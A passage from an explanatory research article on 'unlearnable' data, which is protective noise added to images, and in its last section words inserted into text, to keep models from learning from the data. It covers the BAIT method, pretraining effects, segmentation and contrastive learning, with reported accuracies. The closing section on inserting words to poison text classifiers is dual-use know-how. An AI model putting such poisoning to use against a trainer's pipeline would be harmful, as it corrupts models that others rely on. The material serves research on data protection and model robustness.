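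Coarse noise stays more effective than fine noise in some cases, but not all. The hypercube patches, which are coarse, lowered the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 more than error-minimizing noise did. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 36.98% with the patches and 55.53% with error-minimizing noise, almost the same as the 55.73% with clean images. But game-theoretic noise was the most effective of the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, and it seems to depend on fine detail, since light JPEG compression (a quality of 90) raised accuracy from 23.17% to 60.94%.

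A data owner who knows the trainer's pretrained weights can design noise that still works on a model that starts from them. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* tested this, and its most effective noise reduced accuracy to about 28% for a network whose first two blocks were frozen. Accuracy was 45% or more with other pretrained weights, so the noise had relied on details of one network.

### A pretrained network that still fails

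The improvement from pretraining seems to conflict with the 2022 experiment in which a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images still failed after further training on images with one pixel altered. That network had already learned the CIFAR-10 classes from CIFAR-10 images, so it should have had a larger advantage than one pretrained on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues did not report its accuracy.

Pretraining on less relevant images seems to help less. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 48.58% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after pretraining on images of house numbers. However, a poor match between the datasets can't explain Wu and colleagues' result.

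The kind of noise is one possible explanation. Early layers that don't amplify faint noise may still respond strongly to a pixel that has changed from black to white. Li, Xu and colleagues did not test the one-pixel shortcut, so nobody has compared it with faint noise under the same conditions.

The learning rate also differs. Wu and colleagues list a rate of 0.1 for their convolutional networks, a hundred times higher than in the ImageNet experiment, but don't give a separate rate for the pretrained network. A higher rate lets a network move further from its pretrained weights. The two-cue model used earlier to explain gradient starvation shows why this could matter.

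Suppose pretraining reverses the cue sizes from the earlier example, so that the content cue has a size of 3 and the noise cue a size of 1. The content cue still points to the right label for 90% of images, and the noise cue does so for all of them. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. The table shows how much each cue adds to the right label's lead when the two cues agree.

| Training step | Noise | Content |
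|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

The pretrained model at first relies far more on the content than on the noise, but by the tenth step it relies more on the noise. After the first step, most of the remaining loss comes from the 10% of images whose content is misleading. Training reduces this loss by making the model rely more on the noise and less on the content. The content loses the advantage it had from pretraining because the noise matches the label in every image. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, the same change would take about a hundred times as many steps.

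This pressure would be weaker in a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself, because the network would make very few mistakes on the one-pixel images at the start. Weight decay could then matter more, but its effect also depends on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, with the other settings unchanged, an unused weight would take about 350 epochs to halve, a hundred times as long as at 0.1.

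Two more experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would continue training the CIFAR-10 network on one-pixel images at a learning rate of 0.001, and the other would train the ImageNet network on error-minimizing noise at 0.1. If the learning rate is the reason, the CIFAR-10 network should keep most of its accuracy and the ImageNet network should lose most of its accuracy.

### Noise that overrides the picture

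Li, Xu and colleagues also designed noise to work against pretrained networks, with a method called BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets). It uses class-wise noise within the usual limit of 8/255. Write $x^i$ for an image of class $i$, $y^i$ for that class's label and $\delta^i$ for its noise. A pretrained surrogate $f_\theta$ first trains on images that carry the noise of their own class. The owner then adds the noise of a *different* class $j$ and adjusts it until the surrogate gives the label of the noise:

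$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\qquad j\ne i .$$

The owner adjusts the ship noise until the surrogate model classifies a picture of a frog with that noise as a ship. The noise is therefore optimized to pass the transplant test, which requires it to override the content of the wrong picture. The "incorrect targets" are used only while the owner is making the noise. In the published data, pictures of ships carry ship noise and the label "ship", so the noise is an ordinary shortcut that predicts the right label.

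The owner picks the wrong class in three stages of increasing difficulty: first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then random classes, and finally the least similar class. A pretrained ResNet-18 trained on the protected images reached 23.68% accuracy after the first stage alone and 14.40% after all three, compared with 84.10% for clean images. Accuracy was 14.82% for a pretrained ResNet-50 and 22.14% for a VGG-11.

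The objective used to compute the noise matters more than whether the surrogate is pretrained. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the older methods a pretrained surrogate, accuracy was still 59.84% with error-minimizing noise and 82.65% with transferable noise. Error-minimizing noise is always computed on a picture paired with its correct label, and a pretrained surrogate can already recognize much of that picture, so the noise has little loss left to remove. BAIT optimizes the noise to counteract the picture's content, which is harder when the surrogate recognizes the picture.

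BAIT noise also transfers between pretrained networks. Li, Xu and colleagues made it with a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet, and it reduced accuracy to 20.58% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and to 9.75% for one pretrained on house numbers. The noise still works after JPEG compression down to a quality of 20, where accuracy was 27.48%, and fails only at a quality of 10, where accuracy was 68.08%, so much of the cue is probably coarse.

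These results support the shortcut explanation with one adjustment. A shortcut has to be easy for the network to learn from its starting state, and a pretrained network can learn the content easily too. Such a network can still learn the noise instead, but only if the noise is strong enough to override content the network can already recognize. Since BAIT uses one pattern per class, orthogonal projection might well remove its noise. Li, Xu and colleagues tested BAIT against JPEG compression and three ways of cutting up or mixing images, but not against projection.

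### Tasks that ask for something else

Protective noise usually predicts the class of an image, but it contains no information about how far away a wall is or where a table ends. If the shortcut explanation is right, the noise should do little harm to a network trained to estimate depth or find the boundaries of objects.

In 2025, Ye and colleagues tested the added noise on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many visual tasks. They trained a single network to name the type of scene, find keypoints, estimate distances and divide the image into regions, all at once. The noise hardly affected the results for any of the four tasks, and the small differences looked like random variation.

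The explanation predicts this result for distances and regions. The result for scene type is harder to explain, because the noise should still predict that label. The other three tasks may force the shared layers to learn content, much as pretraining does. But pretrained networks still lost a good deal of accuracy to most kinds of noise, whereas Ye and colleagues saw almost no loss. They suggest that the tasks conflict, so that no single pattern of noise suits all of them, and that the noise may be more fragile than the features of the images. Training a network on the same protected photographs to classify only the scene type would test whether the extra tasks matter. If that network failed on clean images, the extra tasks must be protecting the classification. If it did well, the noise was too weak on these photographs to begin with.

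Li, Xu and colleagues got a different result for segmentation. They applied BAIT noise, made for CIFAR-10 classification, to Pascal VOC photographs and trained a network to label each pixel by the kind of object it shows. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area, fell from 80.9 to 40.0 for aeroplanes and from 84.4 to 60.4 for birds, but rose from 35.6 to 49.0 for bicycles.

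The difference between the tasks may explain this. Taskonomy's two-dimensional segmentation groups pixels by appearance without naming anything, so noise tied to a class doesn't help. In Pascal VOC, the network must also name the object, and noise that indicates "aeroplane" would be enough for that. The noise would not give the object's outline, which might be why the network kept much of its performance. UnSeg, a method designed for segmentation, reduced the scores to 30.5 for aeroplanes and 16.4 for bicycles.

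### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning uses no class labels at all. The network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, while keeping the features of other images apart. For a copy $a$, its partner $b$ and a set of candidates $z$ that includes $b$, a typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{z}e^{s(a,z)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. To lower the loss, the network has to pick the partner out from the other candidates.

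A shortcut for this task would have to identify the individual image. Suppose there are 256 candidates from ten equally common classes. A network that can't tell them apart has a loss of $\ln 256$, or about 5.5. If it learns to detect class-wise noise, it can narrow the choice to about 26 candidates, and the loss falls to about 3.2. To reduce the loss further, it must distinguish images of the same class, which all share the same noise, so it should keep learning content. Sample-wise noise could be a complete shortcut, but only if part of it remains recognizable in both copies after the random crops and colour changes.

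An image collection isn't safe to learn from just because it has no labels. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to adapt error-maximizing noise to work against contrastive learning. This fits the shortcut explanation, as long as the cue suits the task the network is trained on. Class-wise noise could also cause harm later, if the trainer fits a classifier to the learned features using labelled images that still contain the noise.

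### Words in place of noise

*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) and RegText (2024) use inserted words as the noise in text. If an unusual word appears in every positive film review in a training set and in no negative one, a classifier can learn the word and ignore the rest. If the shortcut explanation is right, adding the word to a negative review would make the classifier label it positive, and deleting the word from the training set would restore ordinary learning.

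Deleting the cue may be harder for text than for images. A trainer could list the words that best predict the label, much as orthogonal projection finds the most predictive directions in image data, but the list would also include words such as "excellent" and "boring", which predict the label because of their meaning. Removing them would remove content. An inserted word is easiest to spot when it is out of place, so the data owner would do better to choose one that could plausibly occur in a review.

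Pretraining is probably the greater obstacle. Most text classifiers now start from a language model that already captures much of a review's meaning, so they can learn from that meaning instead of an inserted word, just as a pretrained image classifier can learn from an image's content instead of the noise. By analogy with BAIT, an owner should choose words that change the model's answer even in a review of the opposite kind, because a word that merely accompanies the right label may add little to what the model already gets from the text.
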